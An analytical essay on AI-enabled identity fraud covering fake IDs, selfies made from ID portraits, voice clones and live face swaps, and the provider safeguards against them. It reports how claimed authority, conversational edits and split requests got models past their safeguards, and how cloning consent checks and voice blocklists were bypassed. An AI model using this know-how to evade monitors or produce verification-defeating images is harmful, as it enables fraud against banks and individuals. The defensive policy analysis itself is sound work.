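The serious misuse is the face morph, which blends two people into one photo and might let both travel on the same passport. A provider should refuse to make one for an official document. For ordinary retouching, I'd have the model explain the relevant country's rule before it edits anything. It could then offer to check the original for shadows or a tilted head, and suggest hanging a white sheet behind the applicant, a tip from the State Department. This is more useful than the edit, since unacceptable photos are the most common reason the department puts passport applications on hold.

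The user's stated purpose is useful when the request is to retouch a photo, though it is nearly worthless when someone asks for a fake licence. Skin-smoothing that is unsuitable for a passport photo is fine for a dating profile, and people have little reason to lie about wanting a passport photo if mentioning it gets them better advice.

### Props and specimens

Film-makers, game designers and novelists have reasons to want a passport from a country that doesn't exist. The risk of harm is small because verification software should have no entry for an invented type of document. Such a passport could still fool a person, particularly one unfamiliar with foreign documents. Dealers have sold "camouflage passports" in the names of countries that no longer exist under those names, such as British Honduras, which relied on officials not knowing their geography. "Invented" should therefore mean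 plainly fictional, and exclude defunct states and near-copies of real designs.

The output rule doesn't clearly settle whether a model should make a fantasy film's prop passport from an invented country, because the rule depends on what counts as a government ID. AI or Not's audit concerned documents from real countries, and a rule limited to those would allow the prop. But a filter would then have to recognise documents from around 200 countries, and a cautious provider might prefer to block anything that looks like a passport. I think that would be a mistake, because using an invented country removes most of the danger and works just as well for a fantasy film.

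Refusing to generate real passport designs does restrict some legitimate work, such as a spy film set in Washington. The director could show a closed passport or keep the page out of focus, but a close-up of an American data page needs an American design. The provider can reasonably decline that request and leave it to a prop maker, who knows the client and supplies a physical object for a particular production. A model would generate a file that works equally well in a film or in a bank's app.

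Users can build up a picture through several edits, so a prop from an imaginary kingdom can end up with a real country's name and crest. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend testing whole sequences of edits. The provider also needs to judge each finished picture instead of relying on its approval of the first one.

Marked specimens of real IDs are useful for training bar staff and bank clerks, or for showing customers where to find their document number. But a large "SPECIMEN" across the card may not prevent misuse. The Atlantic's reporter took a sample licence from the website of Washington, D.C.'s motor vehicle department and had ChatGPT edit it into a fake licence. The reporter doubted it would fool airport security, but thought it might work on a hotel receptionist who accepted a photo of an ID.

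A visible mark is useful only if models refuse to remove it, and a provider controls only its own model's refusals. A mark that crosses the portrait and the printed fields is harder to remove than one in a corner, but image models are good at filling in the hidden part of a picture. Marks also work only if the recipient acts on them. Wu and colleagues describe a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. Its publisher was detained even though the post was labeled as AI-generated.

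I'd refuse to draw photorealistic specimens of current IDs, with or without a mark. People lose fairly little from this refusal. Motor vehicle departments and passport offices often publish their own samples, which the model can direct people to, and a clerk can learn where to look from a flat diagram with labelled boxes. A diagram can't show how the real card's printing and holograms look, but a model's imitation would be a poor guide to that anyway.

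### Changing the name or portrait on a real ID

Requests for fake ID images have the fewest legitimate uses and lead most directly to fraud, since the output is ready to submit. According to AI or Not's *AI Generates Fake IDs* (2026), every field on the documents in its audit was editable, so an attacker could keep changing details until some combination passed a target's checks. An attacker couldn't do this with a stolen template whose details are fixed. AI or Not did not test its documents against any automated verification system, so its audit doesn't show how soon an attacker would succeed.

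Journalists have shown that editing images of identity documents can be easy. Wu and colleagues cite two Chinese outlets, Jiemian News and ThePaper, that replaced portraits, names and dates in April 2026 by describing the changes to a model in conversation. Wu and colleagues caution that these tests don't show how often people forge documents this way or how reliably a given model does it.

Under even the narrow rule, providers should refuse to edit an image of a licence, because the potential harm is concrete and the creative value is tiny. Some people would ask for innocent reasons. Someone who has just married or changed gender, for example, might want to see their new name on their licence before the real one arrives. But the edited image has no legal use, and they would enjoy a mock-up of a made-up membership card almost as much.

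To apply the refusal, a provider has to look at the upload and the instruction together, because a photo of a licence and a request to replace one name with another are each innocuous on their own. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes such a combined analysis, aimed at malicious edits.

Providers should allow users to visibly redact ID images. A tenant emailing a passport copy to a letting agent may want to black out the document number first. The agent can see that something is missing and ask for it, so nobody is deceived. A filter that blocked all edits to ID images would stop people from protecting their own data, which seems perverse for a rule meant to prevent identity fraud.

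### Selfies made from an ID portrait

Here a user uploads a picture of an ID and asks for a casual phone photo of the person on it. As the face match example showed, the generated photo can match the document more closely than a photo of the real customer does. Someone with a stolen ID could use it as the matching photo an application requires, at least where the liveness check is weak or absent.

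The output rule wouldn't block this request, because a selfie isn't a document and no provider will ban selfies. The narrow rule would generally allow it too. People have ordinary reasons to ask. They may want a new profile picture, or the only surviving photo of a grandfather may be on an old identity card.

I favor the deception test, mainly because the user uploads an ID. Most people who want a nice picture of themselves have dozens of better photos than the one on their driving licence. A request to turn an ID into something resembling a fresh phone photo is unusual, and it matches what a remote identity check requires. A provider can adopt a simple rule against making new photorealistic pictures of a person from an image of their identity document. The provider can apply this rule by checking the input and output, without judging whether the user's story is true.

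For most honest users, a partial answer works well. The model can repair the grandfather's original portrait, removing creases and stamps without generating a new pose, or it can render him in the style of an oil painting. Someone who wants a profile picture can upload a different photo.

This rule leaves a large gap because it applies only when the upload still looks like a document. A portrait against a white background could have come from a passport, a staff directory or a school yearbook, and refusing to edit all such portraits would block a lot of ordinary photo editing. Consent-based protections don't close the gap either. Jang describes an opt-out list for people who don't want OpenAI's models to depict them, which OpenAI introduced to address the problem of depicting public figures, but a private person whose licence has leaked is unlikely to know that they need to opt out.

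### A person holding an ID and a handwritten code

Some exchanges and online marketplaces ask customers for a photo of themselves holding their ID next to a slip of paper with a code on it. The code is meant to show that the photo is new, and the pose is meant to tie the person to the card. A model that can generate the whole scene defeats both purposes.

AI or Not describes an April 2026 example in which someone used Grok to make a clip of a "French woman" showing an ID card that appeared to be hers. One model had generated both the fake woman and the fake card in a single session. The company says verification teams worry about this pairing of a document with a matching persona. It also saves the fraudster from having to match a face across separate tools.

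Very few people want a picture of someone holding an ID card and a sheet of paper for its own sake. A verification company might need one for a help page that shows customers how to hold the card, and a news site might want one to illustrate an article about fraud. A line drawing would work for both. I wouldn't offer a photorealistic version with a blank card and blank paper, since someone could fill in the blanks later. Putting an invented issuer on the card makes the card safe, but the rest of the scene could still be misused.

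Under the output rule, a provider refuses because the scene contains an ID. The deception test also leads to refusal, and it has fewer gaps because it also covers a person holding only a handwritten code, which some sites accept without any document. The narrow rule should probably lead to refusal as well. Jang is concerned about everyday uses that a cautious company fails to imagine, but it's hard to imagine many for a photo that is usually shown to a verifier.

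### Synthetic IDs for fraud detectors

People who build fraud detectors have the best case for an exception. They need many examples of genuine and forged documents, but real IDs are sensitive and scarce. Xie and colleagues describe how the US General Services Administration recruited 3,991 people to photograph their documents and faces for a study of whether commercial verification services treat racial and ethnic groups equally. Each additional group and document type raises recruitment costs, and the groups that matter most for a fairness audit are often underrepresented.

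Synthetic documents avoid much of this. Xie and colleagues released 359,240 of them, covering ten types of European ID, and people have downloaded their previous collection more than 11,000 times. A provider that refuses all requests for synthetic IDs therefore withholds something defenders have shown they want.

The usual partial answers, invented document templates and visible marks, don't help much in training forgery detectors. Xie and colleagues say that an earlier dataset, built on a template its makers designed, can hardly generalise to real types of document. A detector trained on an imaginary country's cards learns their layout and typefaces, and has to be retrained for a Spanish licence. If only the forgeries carry a visible mark, the detector can learn to look for the mark instead of the forgery, and if every card carries one, it hides some of the detail needed for detection.

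Refusing still hinders the work less than this suggests, because a general image model isn't the ideal tool for most of it. Researchers need to know which field on each card is false, and to vary one feature at a time. The system that Xie and colleagues built fills in a known template and records what it did. In their tests, fraud detectors' responses to these documents were closer to their responses to real ones than when the team filled in the fields with general image-generation methods.

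But detectors also have to recognise the output of the popular image models, and the only way to get realistic examples is to generate them. AI or Not, for example, reports that its detector caught all the fake IDs from its audit. It could run that test only because the models had produced documents that its preferred rule would forbid.

"I'm training a fraud detector" is a claim of authority, and such claims worked on every model in that audit. Providers should refuse an anonymous user of a consumer app who makes this claim. They should handle the exception for researchers through a separate arrangement, in which they know who the researchers are and what they will do with the files. Wu and colleagues likewise recommend accountable vetting of customers for high-risk API uses.

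### Avoiding an age check for privacy

Suppose someone old enough to visit a lawful pornography site doesn't want to send it a selfie, and asks an image model for the face of an invented 40-year-old to send instead. This person isn't stealing money or anyone's identity.

The civil-liberties argument for helping them is strong. Adults can lawfully read and watch many things they would not want linked to their name or face, and a record of visits to a gay site could endanger someone with a hostile family or government. Users have to trust that a company they didn't choose will delete their data as promised. In October 2025, Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor used to review age appeals. Age estimation can also mistake young-looking adults for minors, and some adults have no ID to fall back on. Using an invented face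 therefore seems closer to giving a false birthday on a shop's loyalty form than to committing bank fraud.

Courts haven't fully accepted this argument. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age verification on many pornography sites, and treated the burden on adults as incidental to protecting children. Three justices dissented and would have made Texas meet a stricter standard. The ruling settles what a state may require of websites under the First Amendment, but leaves open whether an image model should help an adult who objects to age checks.

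I think the best reply is that the provider can't give this help only to adults. A 15-year-old can send the same request, with the same complaint about privacy, and the resulting face works just as well. Some determined teenagers will borrow an older brother's face or find a site that doesn't check, as defenders of the adult can point out. But others would give up, and an image model that produces a suitable face on demand makes it easier for all of them to get past the check. Even Jang, who otherwise argues for permissive rules, chose stronger protections when a decision involved people under 18.

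I'd therefore decline when the user says the face is for passing an age check, and answer when someone simply asks for a portrait of a middle-aged person. Unfortunately, this penalizes adults for being candid, since they could get the picture by not mentioning the age check. I don't see a way around this, because portraits of invented adults are among the most ordinary requests to image models, and refusing them all would be absurd.

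The refusal shouldn't treat the user as a criminal or end the conversation. The model can explain what different age checks reveal to the site, and suggest looking for one that reveals only whether the visitor is over 18. If the site requires a document, the model can help the user black out everything except the portrait and the date of birth. The site may reject the redacted copy, but it won't be deceived, because the redactions are visible.

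## What should voice-cloning and live face-swapping services do?

An image model can refuse to draw a driving licence because a licence is recognisable. Voice services rarely get such a clear signal. Suppose a user asks for "Yes, that's right, please go ahead" in a cloned voice. The line could be for a dubbed film or for a fraudulent call to a bank. The harm depends on whose voice is cloned and who hears it, which the service can't tell from the text.

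Filters on the script still have some use. In *Statement of Justin Brookman*, US Senate testimony for the non-profit product tester Consumer Reports, Brookman (2025) recommended that cloning tools block phrases common in scams. Such a filter would catch a script about a car crash, a jail cell and an urgent need for cash. It would also block a bank's training recording about the same scam, and it would miss a script in which the caller gives a date of birth and asks for an account balance.

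Live output leaves little time for any filter. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish speech system that starts playing a cloned voice about a tenth of a second after the request. The system splits long texts into chunks and checks the later ones for faults such as long pauses, but it sends a chunk unchecked if waiting would stall playback. These are quality checks, but a safety filter that took too long would also have to either interrupt the speech or let it through. Live face swaps are even harder to filter because there is no script, and no finished video exists until the call is over. The software replaces the face frame by frame as the user talks and moves.

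The best time to refuse is at enrolment, when the user loads the voice or face to imitate. The service then has a sample, time to examine it, and a chance to ask for proof that the person in it consented.

### Fooling a bank's software and fooling a banker

A cloned voice can deceive a machine or a person. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), a paper on how AI undermines trust in what people see and hear, describes voice as both an authentication factor, as when a bank authorises transfers by phone, and a "trust signal" between people who know each other.

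The February 2026 scam at Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, deceived only people. Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who seemed to be a senior lawyer then confirmed the instruction, and Molesini had the finance department send €95 million abroad. *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the callers had used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

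The voice was only part of the deception. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), which draws on a Milan court's seizure decree, describes eleven payment instructions on the law firm's headed paper and a power of attorney that Intesa's top management had apparently signed. Fideuram's head of finance also got a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the company's chief executive, saying that Molesini would be in touch about urgent transfers. The fraud might have worked without the phone call. Between €35 million and €39.5 million is still missing, depending on the source. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reported similar frauds at two other Italian banks, involving €24 million and €2 million.

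No check on customers would have helped Fideuram, because the chairman really did order the transfers. A voice service would also have had little reason to suspect fraud, since the lawyer was not a celebrity and lawyers routinely confirm transactions. If the fraudsters used a hosted service, its one good chance to stop them was to ask for the lawyer's consent before cloning his voice.

Families face the same problem with less money at stake. One Consumer Reports member in New York, quoted by Brookman, went to the bank to withdraw $5,000 for a grandson who had supposedly crashed a car. The teller said it was a scam, but the member didn't believe it because the voice had sounded so surely like the grandson's. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, passed on a marketing professor's advice that every family agree on a safe word. This costs nothing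 and works however good the clone is, as long as a frightened parent remembers to ask for it.

Banks can do more about the software that matches callers' voices, since they can stop relying on it. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used an AI clone of his own voice to get past the voice check on his Lloyds Bank account. Two years later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authority to move large sums, which he called crazy. Altman also co-founded a company that offers a different way to prove that someone is human. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) quotes Rahul Sood of Pindrop, a security company that sells defences against account takeovers, as saying that call centres remain a target for them. Banks seldom publish details of their telephone checks, so outsiders can't easily tell how many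 have dropped voice matching or now use it as only one signal among several. A cloned voice poses little threat to a bank that asks callers to approve payments in its app.

### Proof that the speaker agreed

The weakest consent check is a checkbox. It doesn't stop anyone willing to lie, but it gives the company a clear breach to cite when it closes an account.

In a March 2025 report, Consumer Reports examined whether six cloning services required anything more. Its researchers used publicly available audio to try to clone a colleague's voice on each service. The table combines Brookman's account of the results with details from NBC Miami.

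| Service | Consent check | Price of a custom clone | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ElevenLabs | A tick-box or similar statement | $5 | Cloned easily |
| Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A tick-box or similar statement | Free | Cloned easily |
| Resemble AI | A phrase recorded live | $1 | Researchers got round the check |
| Descript | A recorded statement of consent | Free | Check "somewhat effective" |

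Such a small test can show that a service has no safeguard, but it can't measure how often a good safeguard fails. Resemble AI's result suggests that a live recording proves little unless the service can tell a person speaking from a playback, the problem liveness checks address for faces. Companies may also have a legal reason to do better. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* warned that products with minimal safeguards may break existing consumer protection law.

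Error rates are available for a more recent check by PatientDesk AI, the company behind Alania-2. The speaker has 15 minutes to read aloud, in a web browser, a random sentence drawn from about three million. Speech recognition software confirms the words, and the system compares the voice with the recordings that the user uploaded. An impostor therefore can't pass with only old recordings of the victim or by reading the sentence in their own voice.

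In a test on 13 consenting speakers, Saygili and colleagues found that this comparison would reject 0.5% of genuine readings and accept 0.45% of impostors. The impostor figure comes from 2,460 pairs of recordings, but the figure for genuine readings comes from only 84. One rejection in 84 would be 1.2%, so the 0.5% must be a statistical estimate, not a count. The check probably rejects few honest users, but a test with more speakers could easily produce a different number.

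The bigger limitation is that the impostors in the test were other people speaking naturally, whereas a fraudster could submit a clone. The company's quick clones typically scored around 0.65 for similarity to the real speaker, and the consent check accepts anything from 0.45. If both scores use the same scale, as seems likely, an average clone would pass. A voice comparison doesn't show where the sound came from, just as a face match doesn't distinguish a photograph from a generated picture. PatientDesk's service therefore refuses to speak any sentence currently in use as a challenge, but it can't stop other services from speaking it. NBC Miami noted the same weakness in Descript's check. Software that detects synthetic speech could catch some of these clones, but it would also reject more genuine readings.

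PatientDesk requires this check only for "professional" clones, which are trained on one to five minutes of speech. For "instant" clones, which need 3 to 30 seconds, it relies on the user's statement that the speaker has consented. This seems backwards, because a fraudster with a short clip from social media needs the instant version, while people who order a professional clone mostly have the speaker available anyway. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge the gap and plan to add live verification for instant clones. ElevenLabs also advertises a technological check only for its professional tool. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (August 2026) still described consent workflows as something developers are exploring.

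The check would take most users very little time. In 2024 the journalist Scott Nover made a professional ElevenLabs clone of his own voice and described the process in *Hello?*. He talked into a microphone for 12 minutes and then waited about two hours. Reading out one more sentence would have added little to that. The extra step would be more noticeable with an instant clone, which is supposed to be quick, but it would still take less than a minute.

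The comparison needs biometric data, which some users will reasonably dislike handing over. PatientDesk asks users to consent to this separately, never stores the numerical voiceprints, and deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training. Keeping every voiceprint would create a database that fraudsters would want to steal.

All cloning services should require a real person to read a sentence aloud, live, before imitating their voice, including for instant clones. This would stop the casual misuse that a tick-box allows and force a determined fraudster to find a second tool or a willing accomplice. It would not stop people from being paid to read the sentence, just as identity mules are paid to complete selfie checks for others.

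### Lists of blocked voices

Some services refuse to clone particular people's voices, whatever the user claims. ElevenLabs introduced its list of "no-go voices" in early 2024, after someone used its software for a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden and discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. An early version of ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* covered political figures, including those in the US and British elections. The current version covers "prominent public figures", and the company's safety page adds celebrities and other high-risk voices.

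A blocklist compares each new sample with stored voiceprints of the people on it. It is suited to stopping scams that depend on fame, such as fake investment advice from Elon Musk, and it requires nothing from the user. It might also help prevent some targeted frauds. In 2025 fraudsters imitated an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which he later got back, according to Reuters. A list that included ministers from every large country could have caught that clone.

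Voice blocklists can fail even for the most famous voices. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that its journalists could still clone Biden's voice after the block took effect. That test is old, and ElevenLabs may have improved its matching since. Looser matching would catch more altered samples but also block more people who sound like someone famous. Blocklists also stop satire unless the company makes exceptions by hand.

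The main problem with using blocklists to protect identity verification is that nearly all victims are not public figures. The person whose bank account a fraudster wants to empty is not on any list, and Fideuram's lawyer probably wasn't either. An opt-in register for private individuals would help only those who signed up, and would need their voiceprints. A blocklist is worth having as a supplement, mostly to protect elections and celebrities.

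### Uploaded faces and consented avatars

OpenAI tried a much stricter approach to faces when it launched Sora 2, its video generator. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (30 September 2025), it restricted uploads of images of photorealistic people and blocked all video uploads. Users couldn't generate public figures from a written description. The main way to appear in a video was a "cameo", an avatar that a person created of themselves and that others could use only with permission.

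These limits stopped someone with a stolen selfie from using it directly to make a video of the victim. They also blocked many innocent requests, such as animating an old family photograph. OpenAI later relaxed them. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, by 23 March 2026 users could upload pictures of people after attesting that they had consent. OpenAI applied stricter safeguards to videos made from these pictures than to its avatars, by then called characters, and watermarked the videos when users shared them.

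So within six months the company went from restricting uploads of real people to relying partly on a statement of consent, much like the one Consumer Reports had found inadequate for voices. The extra filters make the comparison a little unfair, but it's hard to know how well they prevent fraud. In its launch tests, OpenAI found that its safeguards blocked 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe outputs and allowed 94.6% to 99.1% of harmless ones, depending on the category. The six categories were sexual content with a real person's likeness, sexual content without one, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism, so the tests didn't cover fraud or impersonation. OpenAI also acknowledged in the same document that some deceptive content is hard for classifiers to detect because it depends so much on context.

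Consented avatars are the best of these arrangements for most creative work. The person depicted decides who can use the avatar, and can withdraw access or delete videos at any time. But they can't remove copies that others have already downloaded, and they have to give the company a good recording of their face and voice to set up the avatar. A fraudster who takes over the account can also use the avatar.

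Upload limits and avatars don't stop a fraudster from generating an invented person from a written description. In that case, a service has to base refusals on what the output would show, for example by declining to generate someone holding an ID up to the camera.

### Live face swaps

Brookman told the Senate in 2025 that criminal groups abroad were already running romance scams with the latest models, which could swap a face and a voice in real time and so let scammers respond naturally to their victims. A hosted service that offers live swaps should first apply the enrolment rule it would use for voices. Either the person whose face will be used should appear on camera and agree, or the user should pick from a library of faces that people have licensed.

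A licensed face removes the risk to a particular victim, but a fraudster could still use it to open an account in an invented name or sit a job interview as somebody else. Services should therefore apply three further controls to the stream itself.

One option is to delay the video by a few seconds so that a classifier can check the frames before anyone else sees them. It could detect an ID card held up to the camera, or a face that no longer matches the enrolled one. Viewers of a broadcast wouldn't notice the delay, but a gap of several seconds after every sentence would make a conversation frustrating. It would also disrupt a fraudster's live interview. The control fails when nothing on screen looks suspicious, as in most video calls.

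A visible mark works better on calls. A label in the picture shows the other person that the face is synthetic, whatever the conversation is about. It has to be hard to crop out, and verification software has to recognise it, which isn't guaranteed. Placing the label partly across the face would interfere with a face match even if the software didn't recognise it, but performers would hate that. A service could reasonably use a small mark for broadcasts on its own site and a large one for video sent elsewhere.

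The equivalent for a voice is a spoken notice at the start of a call. Labels that only machines can read can't replace it, because the person on the other end of the call doesn't hear them. Alania-2, for example, marks every response as AI-generated in its headers, which are technical data that travels with the file.

Finally, a service can restrict where the swapped video goes by showing it only on its own pages and declining to supply it as a camera feed for other apps. This would prevent most direct use in verification, because a bank's app would never receive the stream. It would also rule out ordinary video calls, which are probably what many customers want, so the company might offer the camera feed only to customers it has vetted. Someone could still film the screen, but many liveness checks test for that.

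### Tracing a clone to an account

Most of the controls above try to prevent misuse, but tracing helps after it has happened. While its product was still in beta, ElevenLabs claimed it could link any generated audio to a specific user, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*. Tracing was used within days of the Biden robocall. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) cited a person familiar with the matter, who said the company suspended the account once the recording was traced to its creator.

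Four of the six services Consumer Reports tested asked for only a name, an email address or both, so a suspended user could easily return with a new address. Consumer Reports recommended also collecting credit card details so that fraudulent audio can be traced to someone. During its beta, ElevenLabs considered requiring payment details, full ID and manual review of every request. It now says it vets customers at sign-up.

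Tracing also needs a recording. The Biden call reached thousands of voters, some of whom saved it, but a fraudster's call to a bank chairman or a grandparent usually leaves no audio to examine. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that YouTube's system for finding imitations of its creators now uses voice as well as faces. That system can search only what people upload, so it would miss these calls too. ElevenLabs lets people report unauthorised use of their voice, but they first have to find out about it.

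Even a perfect trace would have come late at Fideuram, where, according to Williams, the transfers took three days and a Portuguese bank raised the alarm on the last day. Logs would have helped investigators find a culprit, and perhaps helped the service spot other clones from the same account. But logs cost money to keep and put users' privacy at risk, so a service should store the link between an enrolled voice and its owner for longer than it stores the text users type.

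### People with good reasons

Strict enrolment puts almost no burden on dubbing and narration. An actor whose voice a studio wants to use in six languages has a contract and can read a sentence aloud. A podcaster who wants to correct a mispronounced name without re-recording the episode can also read a sentence aloud.

People who have lost their speech are the hardest case. ElevenLabs promotes its technology for restoring a voice after illness or an accident, among other uses, and few uses of AI are easier to defend. But someone who can't speak can't read a random sentence aloud, and may have only a few old voicemails or wedding videos to offer. A rule with no exceptions would exclude the people who need a clone most. Services should offer them a manual route, such as a video call in which the person confirms by typing or nodding and a clinician vouches for them. This takes staff time, and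 a fraudster could try to exploit the reviewer's sympathy, but the requests should be few enough for a careful reviewer to handle.

Deaf and hard-of-hearing people may want a synthetic voice that still sounds like them. Participants in *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026), a study on designing speech software with them, worried about how companies would store cloned voices and who could use them. They linked the risk of misrepresentation to their own position, since how they sound can affect how seriously others take them. They asked for explicit consent and openness about when a voice is synthetic. A spoken notice on every call would make that clear, but a receptionist might mistake the call for a robocall and hang up. Letting these users word the notice themselves ("I'm deaf and I'm using a speech app") would probably work better than a standard warning.

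Witnesses and whistleblowers can hide who they are without taking anyone else's identity. They can use a designed voice that belongs to no real person, or a licensed face. *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), a documentary about the persecution of gay people there, covered its subjects' faces with those of volunteers. That production would have passed a consent check at enrolment. Tracing would have been a greater danger to the subjects, because a log could connect the disguised video to an account and the wrong government could obtain it. A service that hosts such work should store as little data as it can, and a journalist with a serious source might be wise not to use a hosted service.

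Live performers who use their own avatar or an invented character are in a similar position to actors. Impressionists have a harder time getting consent, since the person they imitate will rarely agree to help. A visible label works well enough for comedy, because the audience is meant to know it's an imitation. A service could therefore allow labeled, broadcast-only impressions of public figures and keep the consent rule for everyone else.

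### Software on the user's own computer

None of these measures apply to people who run cloning or face-swapping software on their own machines, where they can also remove any label the software adds. ElevenLabs extends its policy to on-device and on-premises uses that it has agreed to in writing. This gives it grounds to act against a customer who violates the policy, but it first has to find out about the violation.

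A company can also decline to release its model, as PatientDesk did with Alania-2. This has limited benefit when similar models are already public. Most of Alania-2's training audio came from a larger model that anyone can download. That model clones voices from English recordings better than Alania-2 does. Training Alania-2 took about 210 hours of computing time on a high-end chip, not counting data generation, so a modestly funded group could build something comparable.

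Controls at enrolment therefore matter most for people who want a clone in five minutes from a website, including scammers with little technical skill. When scammers don't need such a website, the person who receives the call has to detect the fraud. The Fideuram fraud began with a message from a number that Molesini did not recognise as the chief executive's. Calling the number he already had would have exposed the fraud, even if the fraudsters had made their clone on a laptop.

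## How can a provider infer intent from an ordinary-looking request?

A rule against drawing realistic passports, or against cloning a voice without a live consent check, gives a provider something specific to look for. Many requests that could help a fraudster contain no such clear sign. For example, when someone uploads a portrait and asks for softer light and a plain background, the provider has to estimate from the request and its context whether the picture will be used in a staff directory or to open a bank account in another person's name.

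### Three checks on one request

In September 2026, OpenAI published a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, documenting the model's safety tests and safeguards. The system checks requests at three points. First, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and, if it finds a violation, stops the request from reaching the image model. Otherwise, a monitoring model that can interpret both images and text examines everything the user supplied. It analyses any uploaded image together with the instruction to catch malicious edits. The same monitor then inspects the finished image, and the user sees it only if it passes.

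Each check uses information that the others lack. The user's prompt can reveal a purpose that the selfie alone can't, such as opening an account in a false name. The joint review of the prompt and upload can connect a harmless-sounding change of name with an uploaded licence. Only the final check covers what the model drew, including details nobody requested, such as a real state's seal on a card that the user described only as official-looking.

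OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) gives an idea of how much the prompt and image checks overlap. In tests of the standard mode, an automated grader classified 685 generated images as policy violations. Both checks caught 469 of these, the image check alone caught another 129, and the prompt check alone caught 60. The tests covered all kinds of prohibited images, so the proportions could be quite different for fraud.

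The same card also covers a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before drawing and often turns a prohibited request into a harmless one. The model still produced some prohibited images in this mode, and the prompt check caught only 48% of them, compared with 77% in standard mode. This is probably because the model had already made the requests with suspicious wording harmless, leaving the ones that sounded innocent.

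OpenAI seems to be putting more weight on intent. In April it described the monitor as trained to reason about content policies. By September the description included "prompt intent" and a new joint analysis of image and instruction. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced another version on 4 November. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for that version, covering safeguards and safety evaluations, so parts of the September design may have changed.

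These checks apply to one request at a time. OpenAI mentions suspending accounts for ongoing misuse only in the 2.5 card's section on biological risk. It also mentions broader monitoring outside live requests, and may well review fraud similarly without describing it.

### What counts as evidence

A signal is useful to the extent that fraudsters show it more often than honest users do. Suppose 40% of fraudsters and 2% of honest users start from a picture of an ID card. Seeing one then multiplies the odds of fraud by 20. If equal shares of both groups did it, the odds wouldn't move at all. (These percentages are invented, like those in the other worked examples in this section.)

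The image that the user uploads or requests is harder to disguise than any other evidence of intent. A forged licence has to look like a licence or a bank's software will reject it, so a filter can recognise it by the same features that make it useful. This doesn't work for selfies, because a selfie meant to fool an identity check has to look like an ordinary selfie.

Wording is much easier to change. Checking it catches people who are careless or don't realise they are doing anything wrong, such as a teenager who says which age check the face is for. A fraudster who has been refused once can leave the purpose out next time.

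A sequence of edits can reveal a plan that no single edit does. According to OpenAI, Images 2.6 keeps characters consistent as users edit. Comic artists need that consistency, but so does someone who wants the same invented face on an ID card and in a matching phone photo. A provider that remembers earlier edits can notice when a series of portraits turns into a set of identity evidence, but a user can split the work between accounts or companies. Wu and colleagues also warn that cheap and bulk-processing tiers make it easier to refine images repeatedly and at scale. They want providers to test these tiers for abuse as thoroughly as flagship models.

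An account's history helps a provider interpret a request, and it takes time to fake. One odd request is less worrying if the account has two years of holiday photos and birthday cards. A request for a plain headshot is more worrying if the account has generated forty portraits in an afternoon, each with a different name and birth date. New accounts have no history to check, and most new users are honest. Fraudsters can also buy or steal old accounts.

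Providers should give very little weight to claimed authority, which worked on every model in AI or Not's audit, because anyone can claim it. Such a claim might be informative at first, but it stops being informative once providers rely on it and fraudsters learn to make it. Suppose 350 people ask for a realistic licence, and 50 are real auditors while 300 are fraudsters. All the auditors mention their audit, and so do 30 of the fraudsters, so the claim is true 50 times out of 80, or about 63%. If the provider starts granting requests that mention an audit and all 300 fraudsters learn to mention one, the claim is true 50 times out of 350, or about 14%. That is exactly the share of auditors in the group, so the provider learns nothing from the claim.

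A user's claim deserves more weight if a liar would struggle to back it up, for example when a bank's security team signs a contract and works through a company account. It also deserves weight if lying brings no advantage, as when someone asks for help with a passport photo. A provider should usually believe users who say they want to deceive a bank, since refusing the few who are joking does little harm.

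### When most flags are wrong

Even a good classifier (software that sorts requests into suspicious and ordinary ones) produces mostly false alarms if fraud is rare. Suppose users make 1,000,000 image edits, 0.5% of them fraudulent, and the classifier catches 90% of the fraudulent edits but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The table compares this with a narrow class of 10,000 requests, perhaps edits to pictures of identity documents, where 30% are fraudulent.

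| Invented figures | All image edits | Narrow class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent requests | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Fraudulent requests flagged | 4,500 | 2,700 |
| Honest requests flagged | 19,900 | 140 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18% | 95% |

If *p* is the share of requests that are fraudulent, *c* the share of fraudulent requests caught and *w* the share of honest requests wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are right is *cp* / (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*)). Both columns use the same classifier, but when it screens all edits, most of its flags are wrong because 2% of the many honest requests is far more than 90% of the few fraudulent ones.

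For 95% of its flags across all edits to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one honest edit in 4,200, instead of one in 50. OpenAI says users create 4 billion images a week with its products. At the invented rates, a 2% error would wrongly flag about 80 million images a week, and an error of one in 4,200 would still wrongly flag nearly a million.

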